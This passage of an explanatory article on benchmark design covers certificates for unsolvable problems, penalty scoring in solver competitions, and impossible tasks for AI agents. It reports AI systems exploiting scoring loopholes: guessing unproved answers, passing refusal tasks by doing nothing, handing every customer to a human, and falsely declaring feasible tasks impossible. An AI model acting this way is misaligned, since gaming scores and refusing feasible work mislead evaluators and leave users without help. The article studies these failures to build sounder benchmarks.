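Grouping has much less effect on systems that do better than chance. The table assumes that half of the problems are unsolvable and that errors are independent. The clause-counting row uses the 83% calculated earlier for a mix of random formulas.

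| System | One problem | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Clause counting | 83% | 39% | 16% |
| Failed search, w = 80% | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| Failed search, w = 99% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The problems have to be independent, so six wordings of one formula don't make a group of six. Grouping also requires many problems, since 1,000 make only 100 groups of ten. It also magnifies errors in the answer key. If 1% of the labels are wrong, nearly 10% of the groups of ten contain a wrong label, and a system that answers every problem correctly fails all of those groups.

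### Proving that two graphs differ

Random questions make guessing unlikely to succeed, and in some cases they can also prove a particular "no". Nobody knows a general kind of short certificate for the claim, mentioned in the first section, that two graphs are not the same network under different labels. But Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) that a system can convince a grader of this claim by answering random questions.

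Suppose a system claims that graphs A and B are different. The grader secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, gives its nodes new random labels, and shows the result to the system, which has to say whether it came from A or B. If the graphs are different, the relabeled graph matches only one of them, so a sufficiently capable system can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the relabeled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so no amount of computing power can raise the chance of a right answer above one half. A system whose claim is false therefore has less than one chance in a million of answering 20 such challenges all correctly. Goldreich (2003) notes that the proof takes a constant number of rounds, since the grader can send all the challenges together.

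For example, let A be a ring of six nodes and B two separate triangles. Both have six nodes and six links, and every node has two neighbors. However the nodes are labeled, a system can start at any node and follow the links until it returns to that node. If that takes six steps, the challenge came from A, and if it takes three, it came from B.

A system might say "these graphs are different" only because it searched for a relabeling and failed to find one, but a failed search isn't enough to pass the challenges when the claim is false. When the claim is true, the system can pass by finding the relabeling that connects each challenge to A or B. The protocol replaces one "no" with a series of searches that each have a solution. The grader needs no answer key, only a record of the coin tosses. The system must not be able to see or predict the tosses, and someone who reads the answers later has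 to trust that it couldn't, whereas a written refutation can be checked without that trust.

A perfect score on 20 graph challenges shows that one particular claim is almost certainly true. A perfect score on ten unrelated problems is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a system is probably good at such problems. Interactive proofs also exist for unsatisfiable formulas, but the known general ones require the system to add up values over all 2^n assignments, so they are practical only for small formulas.

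### Making sure the labels are right

Pairs depend on correct labels even more than single items do. If a solver wrongly reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, both members of the pair are satisfiable, and a system can earn credit only by making the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues took all of their labels from the solver MiniSat. A benchmark builder should keep a checked certificate with each member, a satisfying assignment for the satisfiable one and a refutation for the unsatisfiable one. This should take little computation or storage for formulas of the size used in these tests. On Selsam and colleagues' formulas with 40 variables, MiniSat jumped back from a dead end only about ten times on average, so its refutations would be short.

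A builder can also start from a known contradiction. Es-sebbani and colleagues used the two chains of implications described earlier, which together form a loop, and added filler clauses that can be satisfied separately from the loop. The "unsatisfiable" label is certain because adding clauses can never make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, and the builder can store the loop as the refutation. The builder can also make problems harder in a controlled way by lengthening the loop, adding filler or shuffling the clauses. Breaking one implication in the loop would give a satisfiable partner, though Es-sebbani and colleagues did not make pairs.

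Systems may learn to recognize the planted contradictions. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network on pairs of formulas. The unsatisfiable formula in each pair contained one of three small UNSAT cores, each with three to nine clauses, and the satisfiable formula contained the same core with one literal flipped. The network labeled every test formula correctly, apparently by recognizing the three cores, and the researchers saw no sign that it had learned a general way to prove unsatisfiability. In a sense its answers were justified, since a formula that contains a known contradiction is unsatisfiable. But its perfect score doesn't show how it would do on a core it hadn't seen. Benchmark builders who plant contradictions should generate a new one for each pair and vary its size and structure.

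### The River Crossing dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, is a well-known example of what can happen when nobody checks whether the problems have solutions. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes and reported that their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. In one puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people for larger ones. A program simulated a model's proposed moves and counted an answer as correct only if everyone got across.

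*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that six or more actor-agent pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three people. Every list of moves fails on those puzzles, so every model was certain to score zero. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that confirms this. A boat that holds two people is enough for up to three pairs, a boat that holds three is enough for up to five, and a boat that holds four is enough for any number.

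In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restrict the analysis to fewer than six actor-agent pairs because, they explain, larger puzzles need a boat for four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". This in effect concedes that the earlier puzzles had no solution, though they don't say so outright. They also argue that their main finding still holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so Lawsen's objection doesn't affect the result.

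Lawsen's claim that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" is too strong. His comment quotes no model that recognized the puzzle was impossible. The prompt asked for a list of moves and did not offer "impossible" as an answer, and the researchers analyzed only responses in the requested format. A model that recognized the puzzle was impossible might therefore have been marked wrong or left out of the results. The published scores can't show how often that happened.

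Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, using only solvable puzzles and allowing ten attempts at each. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four and, especially, five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests because a boat for four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one stays on the far side, and the other brings the boat back. Repeating this takes everyone across in 197 moves without breaking any rules, because no actor is ever separated from their own agent. Shojaee and colleagues are therefore right that the larger boat makes it a different puzzle. However, Gemini also had little difficulty with the small puzzles in a boat for two, so the early failures they reported were not common to all reasoning models of the time.

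Checking the label would have been easy. With six actor-agent pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either side of the river, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, possible positions. A program can follow every sequence of legal moves from the starting position and confirm that none of them gets everyone across.

The builder could then have kept the impossible puzzles, with "impossible" as a permitted answer, and paired each with a version that has one more seat in the boat. But anyone who knows the rule could label both versions from the numbers of actors and seats, without planning any crossings. Requiring a list of moves for the solvable version would rule out this shortcut for that version, but the rule alone would still be enough to answer "impossible" for the other.

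## Scoring rules that make a guess costly

In most of the benchmarks described so far, a wrong "no" scores no lower than a blank answer, so a system whose search fails may as well answer "no". Organizers of competitions between automated solvers have dealt with this problem for years. They ask for evidence where a program can check it, and elsewhere they deduct many more points for a wrong answer than they give for a right one.

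### How the SAT Competition came to require proofs

The SAT Competition ranks SAT solvers by how many formulas they solve within a time limit. In its 2011 main track, a solver that answered "satisfiable" had to print a satisfying assignment, but one that answered "unsatisfiable" did not have to print anything else. *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition* (Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel, 2011) left proofs to a separate certified track, which was experimental and had no prizes or official ranking. A solver could also answer "unknown", and the organizers treated a missing answer as "unknown".

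The SAT Competition's organizers disqualified a solver under *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* (2014) if it reported "unsatisfiable" on a formula that another solver had proved satisfiable. This rule takes almost no extra work to enforce, since the organizers run all the solvers anyway. But it misses every false claim about a formula that no other solver can satisfy, and it can't expose a solver that guesses "unsatisfiable" and happens to be right. Suppose a formula has a 50% chance of being satisfiable, and the other solvers find a solution to 80% of the satisfiable ones. A guess of "unsatisfiable" is then exposed 40% of the time, and one in six of the unexposed guesses is false. Exposure is least likely on the hardest formulas, where solving one more problem is worth the most.

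The organizers had already begun in 2013 to require proofs in the tracks made up only of unsatisfiable formulas. In 2014 a solver got no credit for a proof that the checker rejected, but it stayed in the competition. By 2016 the requirement covered the Main track. Balyo, Heule and Järvisalo (2017) report in *SAT Competition 2016* that an unsatisfiable formula in that track counted as solved only with a valid DRAT proof. The other tracks still accepted claims of unsatisfiability without a proof. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) repeated the requirement for everyone in the Main track.

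Under the current SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, solvers must provide satisfying assignments in every track but proofs only in the Main track. The requirements are stricter about bad proofs than the 2014 rules were, because a wrong certificate now disqualifies a solver just as a wrong answer does. A solver that has neither a solution nor a proof can safely print "unknown", as the SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) instructs.

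Disqualification is a very large penalty. In 2016, the winner of the No-Limits track, which accepted either answer without supporting evidence, solved 178 of 350 formulas. If a solver in that position guessed on one more formula, it would gain one point if right and lose all 178 if wrong. Assuming the organizers would discover a mistake, guessing would raise its expected score only if it were more than 178/179 (about 99.4%) sure.

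Requiring proofs can also put a strong solver at a disadvantage. A benchmark that accepts only proofs would have given that winner no credit for any unsatisfiable formula. The solver exploited symmetries, such as the fact that swapping two pigeons in a pigeonhole formula changes nothing. DRAT can express this kind of reasoning, but the solver couldn't write such proofs, so its developers entered it only in the No-Limits track. Balyo and colleagues describe its win there as very decisive.

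### Thirty-two points for a wrong "true"

SV-COMP is a yearly competition for programs that verify other programs. Each task consists of a program and a property, for instance that the program always terminates. A verifier answers "true" if the program has the property and "false" if some run violates it.

| Answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | 2 | −32 |
| "False" | 1 | −16 |
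| "Unknown" | 0 | |

The points for right and wrong answers come from *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), the report on the 2026 competition. *State of the Art in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) lists zero points for "unknown" under the same scheme.

Suppose a verifier needs no witness and believes that "true" is right with probability p. Its expected score for that answer is

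2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is positive only if p is above 32/34. If it believes that "false" is right with probability q, it can expect q − 16(1 − q) = 17q − 16 points, so q has to be above 16/17. The two fractions are equal, about 94.1%. A right "true" earns twice as much because proving correctness is usually harder, but it doesn't need more confidence. If the verifier puts the chance of "true" anywhere between 5.9% and 94.1%, its best answer is "unknown". Under right-or-wrong scoring, where a mistake costs nothing, a guess pays at any probability above zero.

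Giving the same answer every time scores very badly under this scheme. On the 36,402 tasks with C programs, a verifier could earn at most 48,413 points from "true" answers and 12,195 from "false" ones. About two thirds of the tasks are therefore "true", after the competition's weighting of categories. A verifier that always answered "true" would be about 66% accurate, but it would score 48,413 − 32 × 12,195, or about −342,000, even if no witnesses were required.

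### What a validator confirms

In many SV-COMP categories, a right answer earns points only if another program, called a validator, confirms the witness that came with it. A violation witness describes a run that breaks the property, and the validator tries to follow that run to the error. A correctness witness supports the answer "true" and typically contains invariants, which are statements that hold whenever the program reaches a certain point, such as "i is never larger than 10". A correctness witness is closer to a proof outline than to an LRAT file, because the validator still has to show that the invariants hold and that the property follows from them.

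The organizers first check that the witness has a permitted format and matches the answer. They then run every suitable validator and accept the witness if at least one confirms it. If none confirms a required witness, a right answer earns no points, but a wrong answer is still penalized. Guessing with a witness that no validator can use therefore cannot raise the score, regardless of confidence.

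A weak witness may still pass if the validator does the verification itself. Until 2026, validators could spend 15 minutes on a correctness witness, the same limit the verifier had for the whole task. Beyer and Strejček report that the organizers cut this to 5 minutes so that verifiers would supply witnesses that are much easier to check than the original problem. A capable language-model judge raises the same concern because it may fill gaps in an explanation and then credit the answerer for the steps it added.

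In 2026, SV-COMP had no supported correctness-witness format for memory safety, data races, or some programs with arrays or floating-point numbers. For termination and some concurrent programs, validators examined the witnesses, but their verdicts didn't affect the score. In all these categories, a "true" that matches the expected result earns two points without confirmed evidence. Only the 32-point penalty discourages guessing there, and answering still raises the expected score when a "true" is 97% likely to be right.

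### Separate tracks for answers and evidence

SMT solvers, such as z3, decide formulas that can involve numbers, arrays and other data as well as true/false values. Their competition, SMT-COMP, tests bare answers and evidence in separate tracks (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026, *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*). One track takes its name from "model", the specialist term for a satisfying assignment.

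| Track | Formulas | What the solver submits | How organizers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Query | both kinds | "sat", "unsat" or "unknown" | known label, if there is one |
| Model-Validation | satisfiable | an assignment | a program evaluates the formula |
| Unsat-Core | unsatisfiable | an UNSAT core | other solvers vote |

None of the 2026 tracks requires a refutation. In the Unsat-Core track, a solver's score is the number of top-level conditions it leaves out of the core, so listing every condition earns nothing. But the organizers accept a core if more of the checking solvers answer "unsat" than "sat", so the only evidence that it is unsatisfiable is still the solvers' unproven answers. The organizers reduce the risk by using only solvers that made no errors on the same group of problems in the Single Query track.

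In that track, if nobody knows whether a formula is satisfiable, the organizers count any "sat" or "unsat" as correct. If two solvers that made no errors on formulas with known answers disagree, the organizers remove the formula, but neither solver loses points. A wrong answer on a very hard formula therefore earns credit if no other solver answers.

On formulas with known labels, the organizers rank solvers by fewest errors and break ties by most correct answers. A solver with one correct answer and no errors ranks above a solver with a thousand correct answers and one error. No finite penalty per error could guarantee this order, because enough correct answers would outweigh it.

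The prize for the best overall solver uses a milder rule. In each division, or group of related problems, a solver scores the square of the fraction of problems it solves if it makes no errors, and −2 if it makes any. Winterer and colleagues calculate that entering a solver that can solve everything in a division is worthwhile if the chance of an error there is below 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. For a solver that can solve only half of the division, the reward is 0.25 and the limit drops to 0.25/2.25, or 11%. They chose 2 as a compromise, since a harsher penalty could discourage people from entering new and less tested solvers.

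### Setting a penalty for language models

Many language-model benchmarks still score answers as right or wrong. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that four widely used ones, including the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, give no credit for declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the best strategy under such scoring is to always answer.

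A builder can choose a penalty by deciding how sure a system should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. Answering pays if p − c(1 − p) is positive, which means p > c/(1 + c). To require a confidence of t, the builder therefore sets

c = t/(1 − t).

A confidence threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. SV-COMP's 16-to-1 ratio corresponds to a threshold of 94.1%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes prompts with penalties of up to 100 points, which would require 99% confidence.

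Penalties designed for multiple-choice exams are too small to deter informed guessing on yes-or-no questions. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) uses a common version, which deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. With two options the penalty is 1 point, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Tossing a coin has an expected score of zero, but a system that guesses from the number of clauses and is right 83% of the time still averages 0.66 points per item.

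A benchmark with an "unknown" option and a large enough penalty can distinguish two systems that had the same accurate differentiation rate on paired problems. The table assumes that half of the items are unsolvable and that every system except the last solves 80% of the rest.

| System | No penalty | c = 3 | c = 9 | c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutes every unsolvable item, otherwise "unknown" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
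| Answers "no" after every failed search | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Answers "unknown" after every failed search | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always answers "no" | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 | −7.50 |

After a failed search, answering "no" scores better than answering "unknown" when c is 3, because "no" is right 83% of the time and the threshold is 75%. When c is 9, "unknown" scores better.

Penalties deter guessing less as systems get better at searching. If half of the items are unsolvable and a system solves more than 93.75% of the solvable ones, a "no" after a failed search is right more than 94.1% of the time. The system then gains on average from unproved "no" answers, even under SV-COMP's ratio. A penalty also doesn't deter a guess based on a nearly perfect cue, such as a very high clause density. The builder still has to remove such cues and, if only proved answers should earn credit,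 require a refutation.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

A penalty can change a system's answers only if the system has information about the penalty and can use it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on short factual questions with a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, who proposed stating the required confidence in the prompt. Moon gave the threshold in the prompt to 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75% (c = 3), every one scored below a system that always abstains, with averages from −1.08 to −0.23 points per question.

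Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at that threshold from 20% to 91%. The models were responding to the option to abstain, and hardly at all to the penalty for a wrong answer. With the line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% multiplied the penalty by nine, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

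The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it. If the probability is 70%, for example, a model should submit the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

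Larger models may do better. In a study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they too scored below a system that always abstains. Moon's numbers for factual questions may not carry over to yes-or-no answers about formulas, because a system can check a satisfying assignment before submitting it and be practically certain of its "yes". It needs to estimate its confidence only for an unproved "no".

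A builder can run Moon's comparison on any benchmark by giving the same items with at least two penalties. The system should not answer an item under the larger penalty that it declined under the smaller one. In Moon's study, one model version broke this rule on up to 40% of items. The builder can also ask for an answer and a confidence for every item, then apply the threshold outside the model. But when Moon adjusted the confidence scale on one set of questions and applied it to another, this method did worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering the option to abstain.

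### Objections to penalties

A penalty doesn't distinguish a guess from an honest mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer may come from a common misconception the model has learned rather than from random guessing. A system that works carefully through a refutation but misreads one "not" loses as many points as one that guesses wrong without reading the formula. This is reasonable for someone who will act on the answer, because both errors do the same harm. But for someone measuring reasoning, the penalized score mixes skill at solving problems with skill at judging one's own work. Also reporting the system's accuracy when it must answer every item separates the two.

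A large penalty also makes mistakes in the answer key matter more. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a system that answers every item correctly still gets 99% accuracy but averages only 0.83 points when c = 16. SV-COMP lets participants challenge tasks before the organizers announce the results. A language model has no way to challenge a wrong label, so checked certificates for the labels are even more important when the penalty is large.

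Large penalties also make scores noisier. Suppose a system answers 100 items and has a 2% chance of error on each. The number of errors typically varies by about 1.4 from one sample of items to another. This changes plain accuracy by 1.4 points, but with c = 16 each error lowers the total by 17 points, so the total varies by about 24. Comparing two such systems reliably therefore takes many more items than it would with plain accuracy.

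Small penalties may change little. *Check The Scoreboard* compared six alternative scoring schemes with plain accuracy for 31 language models on three multiple-choice tests. With the usual exam penalty, the models ranked much as they did by accuracy. The scheme did show differences that accuracy hides. For example, GPT-5 models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, an older Cohere model, often did. With four options, however, answering is worthwhile under that penalty at any confidence above 25%, so the result is weak evidence about penalties of 9 or 16.

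Exam designers also have reason to be cautious because penalties make students anxious, a concern that *Check The Scoreboard* dismisses for language models. A more relevant problem for AI evaluation is that the prompt may not mention the penalty. A system that learned to answer everything under right-or-wrong scoring will then keep doing so, and its low score will reflect the mismatch between the two scoring rules as well as any lack of ability.

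### Keeping certified answers apart

A single penalized score is hard to interpret even when experts design it. The table, from Beyer and Strejček, lists the three best verifiers for C programs at SV-COMP 2026. "Unconfirmed" means the answer was right but no validator confirmed the required witness.

| Verifier | Score | Solved | Unconfirmed | Wrong "false" | Wrong "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
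| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 736 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 930 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 347 | 2 | 3 |

UAutomizer won although CPAchecker solved about 5,000 more tasks and made fewer errors. This happened because the scoring weights categories to keep a large one from dominating the total. Adding up the points for each task without weighting would have put CPAchecker ahead, by about 35,500 to 28,000. The double reward for "true" doesn't explain the result, because CPAchecker also earned points for more "true" answers, 13,964 against 11,686. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that CPAchecker had made more mistakes.

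The organizers also publish the counts, so anyone can work this out. A language-model benchmark can do the same by reporting five counts each for solvable and unsolvable items: right answers with a valid certificate, right answers without one, wrong answers, "unknown" answers and unusable responses. Missing and cut-off responses count as unusable, not as "unknown". Readers can then apply their own penalty, such as 99 points per wrong answer if they need 99% confidence. Those who can't rely on an unproved "no" can leave out the uncertified answers.

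## Impossible tasks for agents and questions without an answer

An AI agent acts through tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, instead of only writing an answer. Some of the tasks that benchmark builders set for agents can't be done, perhaps because a ticket is non-refundable or a website doesn't list the phone number a user wants, and the agent should then say so. No proof format like LRAT exists for such a claim, and some graders have required no evidence for it.

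### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench, which the company Sierra launched in June 2024, tests customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent handles it by following a written policy and using a database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used agent benchmarks, including this one. They found that an agent that returned immediately, without looking anything up, passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

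The grader compares the final state of the database with the state that the correct actions would produce. For some tasks, it also checks the agent's messages for required text. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the booking and refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task has no required text, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

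An agent that always refuses passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, so the constant-answer baseline is 38%. An agent that tries to help, gets stuck and stops without changing anything passes the same 19.

Several real agents have scored below this baseline. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 language models on the 50 airline tasks, using the same general-purpose agent program for each. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but GPT-5 passed only 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. R1 passed only five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of the 19 that require no action. Unless those runs broke down, R1 must have changed the database when it should have left the data alone. This is a real failure, and a company might well prefer an agent that does nothing to one that issues improper refunds.

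However, some of the answer keys were wrong. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmark page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems in their grading or wording. According to its page for the other 26, some of the answer keys for the 24 excluded tasks required agents to cancel flights against the policy. An agent that correctly refused would have failed those tasks.

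### What later versions changed

Sierra has revised τ-bench several times, but the changes have only partly closed this loophole. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept both original checks and added telecom tasks in which the agent helps a customer fix a phone. A program creates each task by causing one or more faults, such as turning on airplane mode, then confirms that the problem remains until every step of the solution is complete. An agent that does nothing therefore fails all of these tasks. But they all have solutions, so they don't test whether an agent can recognize an impossible request.

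*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes how the scoring changed between releases. In the October 2025 release, airline and retail tasks still had only the two original checks. In March 2026, Sierra added a check to retail tasks in which a language model judges statements about the conversation, but only 40 of the 114 retail tasks have such statements. The airline checks stayed the same. Sierra's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, reports that it also corrected wrong expected actions and tightened the evaluation criteria. Correcting the expected actions doesn't help if the right outcome is an unchanged database and the task has no required text.

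Other researchers still use the airline scoring. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) copies it exactly so that scores can be compared. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but this doesn't affect the score. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (November 2026) uses the airline benchmark partly because the agent should refuse the request in many of its tasks, and in those tasks scoring the outcome can give a different result from scoring the agent's behavior. Sierra has edited the tasks, so a do-nothing agent may no longer score exactly 38%. Nobody seems to have published a new figure, although anyone with the code could easily measure it.

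A grader that reads the conversation can have a similar weakness. *UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to compare conversations from the original τ-bench with expected outcomes, and tells the model to treat a transfer to a human representative as a rejection of the request. An agent that transferred every customer could pass the tasks that require a refusal without looking at any bookings. A transfer is closer to "unknown" than to "no", so a benchmark should count it separately.

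A system trained on such scores can learn to give up. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), researchers trained controllers to choose an agent's next move, including whether to hand the customer over to a human. On τ²-bench, the controllers chose to hand over at all 6,771 decisions. The researchers traced this to their own setup, in which they had cut conversations short and the grader gave no points to a conversation unless the agent or the customer had ended it. Handing over ends the conversation automatically, so it was the only choice that could score above zero. They concluded that they could not use the result to judge how well the controllers choose.

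### Telling an agent that a task may be impossible

An earlier benchmark, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), shows how much one sentence in the prompt can affect whether an agent gives up. It has 812 tasks for agents to carry out on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and other websites. Some are impossible, such as finding the shop's contact number, which the website does not provide. The correct response to these is "N/A" or something equivalent.

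Their first prompt told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. With this hint, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers then removed the hint and reran the test. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks, for models that reasoned in writing before each action.

| Model | Hint | Feasible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognized (of 36) | Overall score |
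|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | no | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |

With the hint, GPT-4 declared 28 impossible tasks and about 426 feasible ones impossible, so only about 6% of these declarations were right. Picking tasks at random would have done almost as well, since 4.4% of all tasks were impossible. GPT-4's recognition rate of 78% on impossible tasks looks respectable because it leaves out the feasible tasks.

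Without the hint, GPT-4 completed only 34 more feasible tasks. It would probably have failed most of the 426 tasks it wrongly called impossible anyway, so the false claims lowered its score by fewer than 426 tasks. They could still do a user considerable harm, because someone told that a task is impossible may stop looking for another way to do it.

The hint lowered GPT-4's overall score but raised GPT-3.5's. Of the 21 tasks that GPT-3.5 gained, 18 were impossible, so the hint had mainly made it more likely to answer "N/A". A builder who reported only the overall score might mistakenly conclude that the hint had made GPT-3.5 better at using websites.

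Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading the impossible tasks accepted even an empty reply. A later release, WebArena-Verified, has audited tasks and answers and uses deterministic grading programs, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). Such a program can reliably reject an empty reply, but if the reference answer is only "N/A", it can't distinguish a careful search from a guess.

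In OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, an agent passes an infeasible task only by ending it with a special action that means "fail". An agent can't pass by staying silent, but it could pass all the infeasible tasks by taking this action at the start of every task, because it doesn't have to give a reason.

Feasible tasks can also break over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because the websites had changed. The benchmark underestimated one agent's success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. If a website had removed a function that a task needed, an agent that correctly reported this would have been marked as failing. Builders who use live websites need to check repeatedly which tasks are feasible.

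The GPT-4 results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about today's agents, but giving up too soon is still a problem. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) identifies it as the main failure on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Giving up fails those tasks because the phone stays broken. On the airline tasks, an agent that gives up too soon could pass every task where the correct outcome is a refusal and no specific text is required.

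### Research problems with no valid answer

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test from 2018, mixes questions that a paragraph answers with similar-looking ones that it doesn't. About half of the test questions have no answer, so a system that always declines to answer scores about 50%. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for their impossible tasks. Confirming that a SQuAD question has no answer is much easier, though, because the system only has to read one paragraph.

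*Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a mathematics problem is flawed. It has 340 sound problems, mostly at graduate or research level, and 99 flawed ones, which contain contradictions, lack a necessary assumption or have more than one answer. The flawed problems come from submissions that the organizers rejected during quality control, so they are natural mistakes by people trying to write good problems, not altered copies of the sound ones.

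A response to a flawed problem is correct if it explicitly states that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It is wrong if it gives a specific answer, or if it declines to answer without addressing whether the problem makes sense. The table gives average scores over three attempts per problem. The last column averages the scores for the two sets, weighted by size, which Son and colleagues don't do.

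| Model | Sound problems | Flawed problems | All 439 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 30.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Always answers "flawed" | 0% | 100% | 22.6% |

The last row assumes that the grader accepts a bare statement that the problem is ill-posed. It might, because under the rules an answer should only "ideally" include an explanation. In that case, always answering "flawed" would beat eight of the eleven models tested on the full set. Son and colleagues also calculate a composite that gives the two sets equal weight and counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts is right. Always answering "flawed" would score 50 on this composite, compared with about 51 for GPT-5 and about 47 for Gemini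 3 Pro.

Counting the best of three attempts is particularly generous for flawed problems. A model that tossed a coin on each attempt to decide whether to call a problem flawed would get credit for 87.5% of the flawed problems. GLM-5 got 49.5% on average but 73.7% with the best of three, so it often gave different verdicts on the same problem. A user asking whether a problem is sound would usually see only one of those verdicts.

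The paper doesn't report how often models called sound problems flawed, so GLM-5's lead on flawed problems could come from skill at finding flaws or from a tendency to call any problem flawed. It got more than 90% of the sound problems wrong on average, and some of those wrong answers may have been false claims of a flaw. But Qwen3-235B's 2.7% is clear evidence that it nearly always treated flawed problems as sound.

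More computation helped GPT-OSS-120B solve problems but not notice flaws. With more reasoning effort and a longer output limit, its best-of-three score rose from 18.5% to 29.7% on sound problems and fell from 60.6% to 55.6% on flawed ones. The drop could be chance, since there were 99 flawed problems, but there is no sign of a gain like the one on sound problems.

The two sets also differ in ways that make them hard to compare directly. The organizers accepted most of the sound problems only after several large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, failed to solve them, so these two models' low scores on sound problems are partly a result of the selection. Rejected submissions may also be less polished, which could give a model a clue. Son and colleagues estimate that up to 5% of the items in their whole collection have substantive errors. If a problem in the sound set is flawed,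 a model that correctly points this out loses the point.

### Asking for the blocking fact

A benchmark can require the agent to name the specific fact that makes the task impossible. For a refused refund, the agent would have to cite the fare type in the customer's booking and the policy clause that excludes refunds for it. For a flawed mathematics problem, it would have to identify the conditions that contradict each other. An agent that does nothing would then fail, as would one that always answers "N/A".

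In one of Son and colleagues' easier published problems, for example, a polynomial f satisfies f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30 for all real x, and the task is to find f(1). If f had degree 2 or more, its leading coefficient would have to equal twice itself, which is impossible. So f(x) = ax + b, and comparing coefficients in the first condition gives a = b = 5. The second condition also holds, and f(1) = 10.

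Changing the 30 to 31 makes the problem contradictory, because the first condition allows only f(x) = 5x + 5, for which f(f(x)) is 25x + 30. Anyone can verify this in a minute, and no further search could find a polynomial that works.

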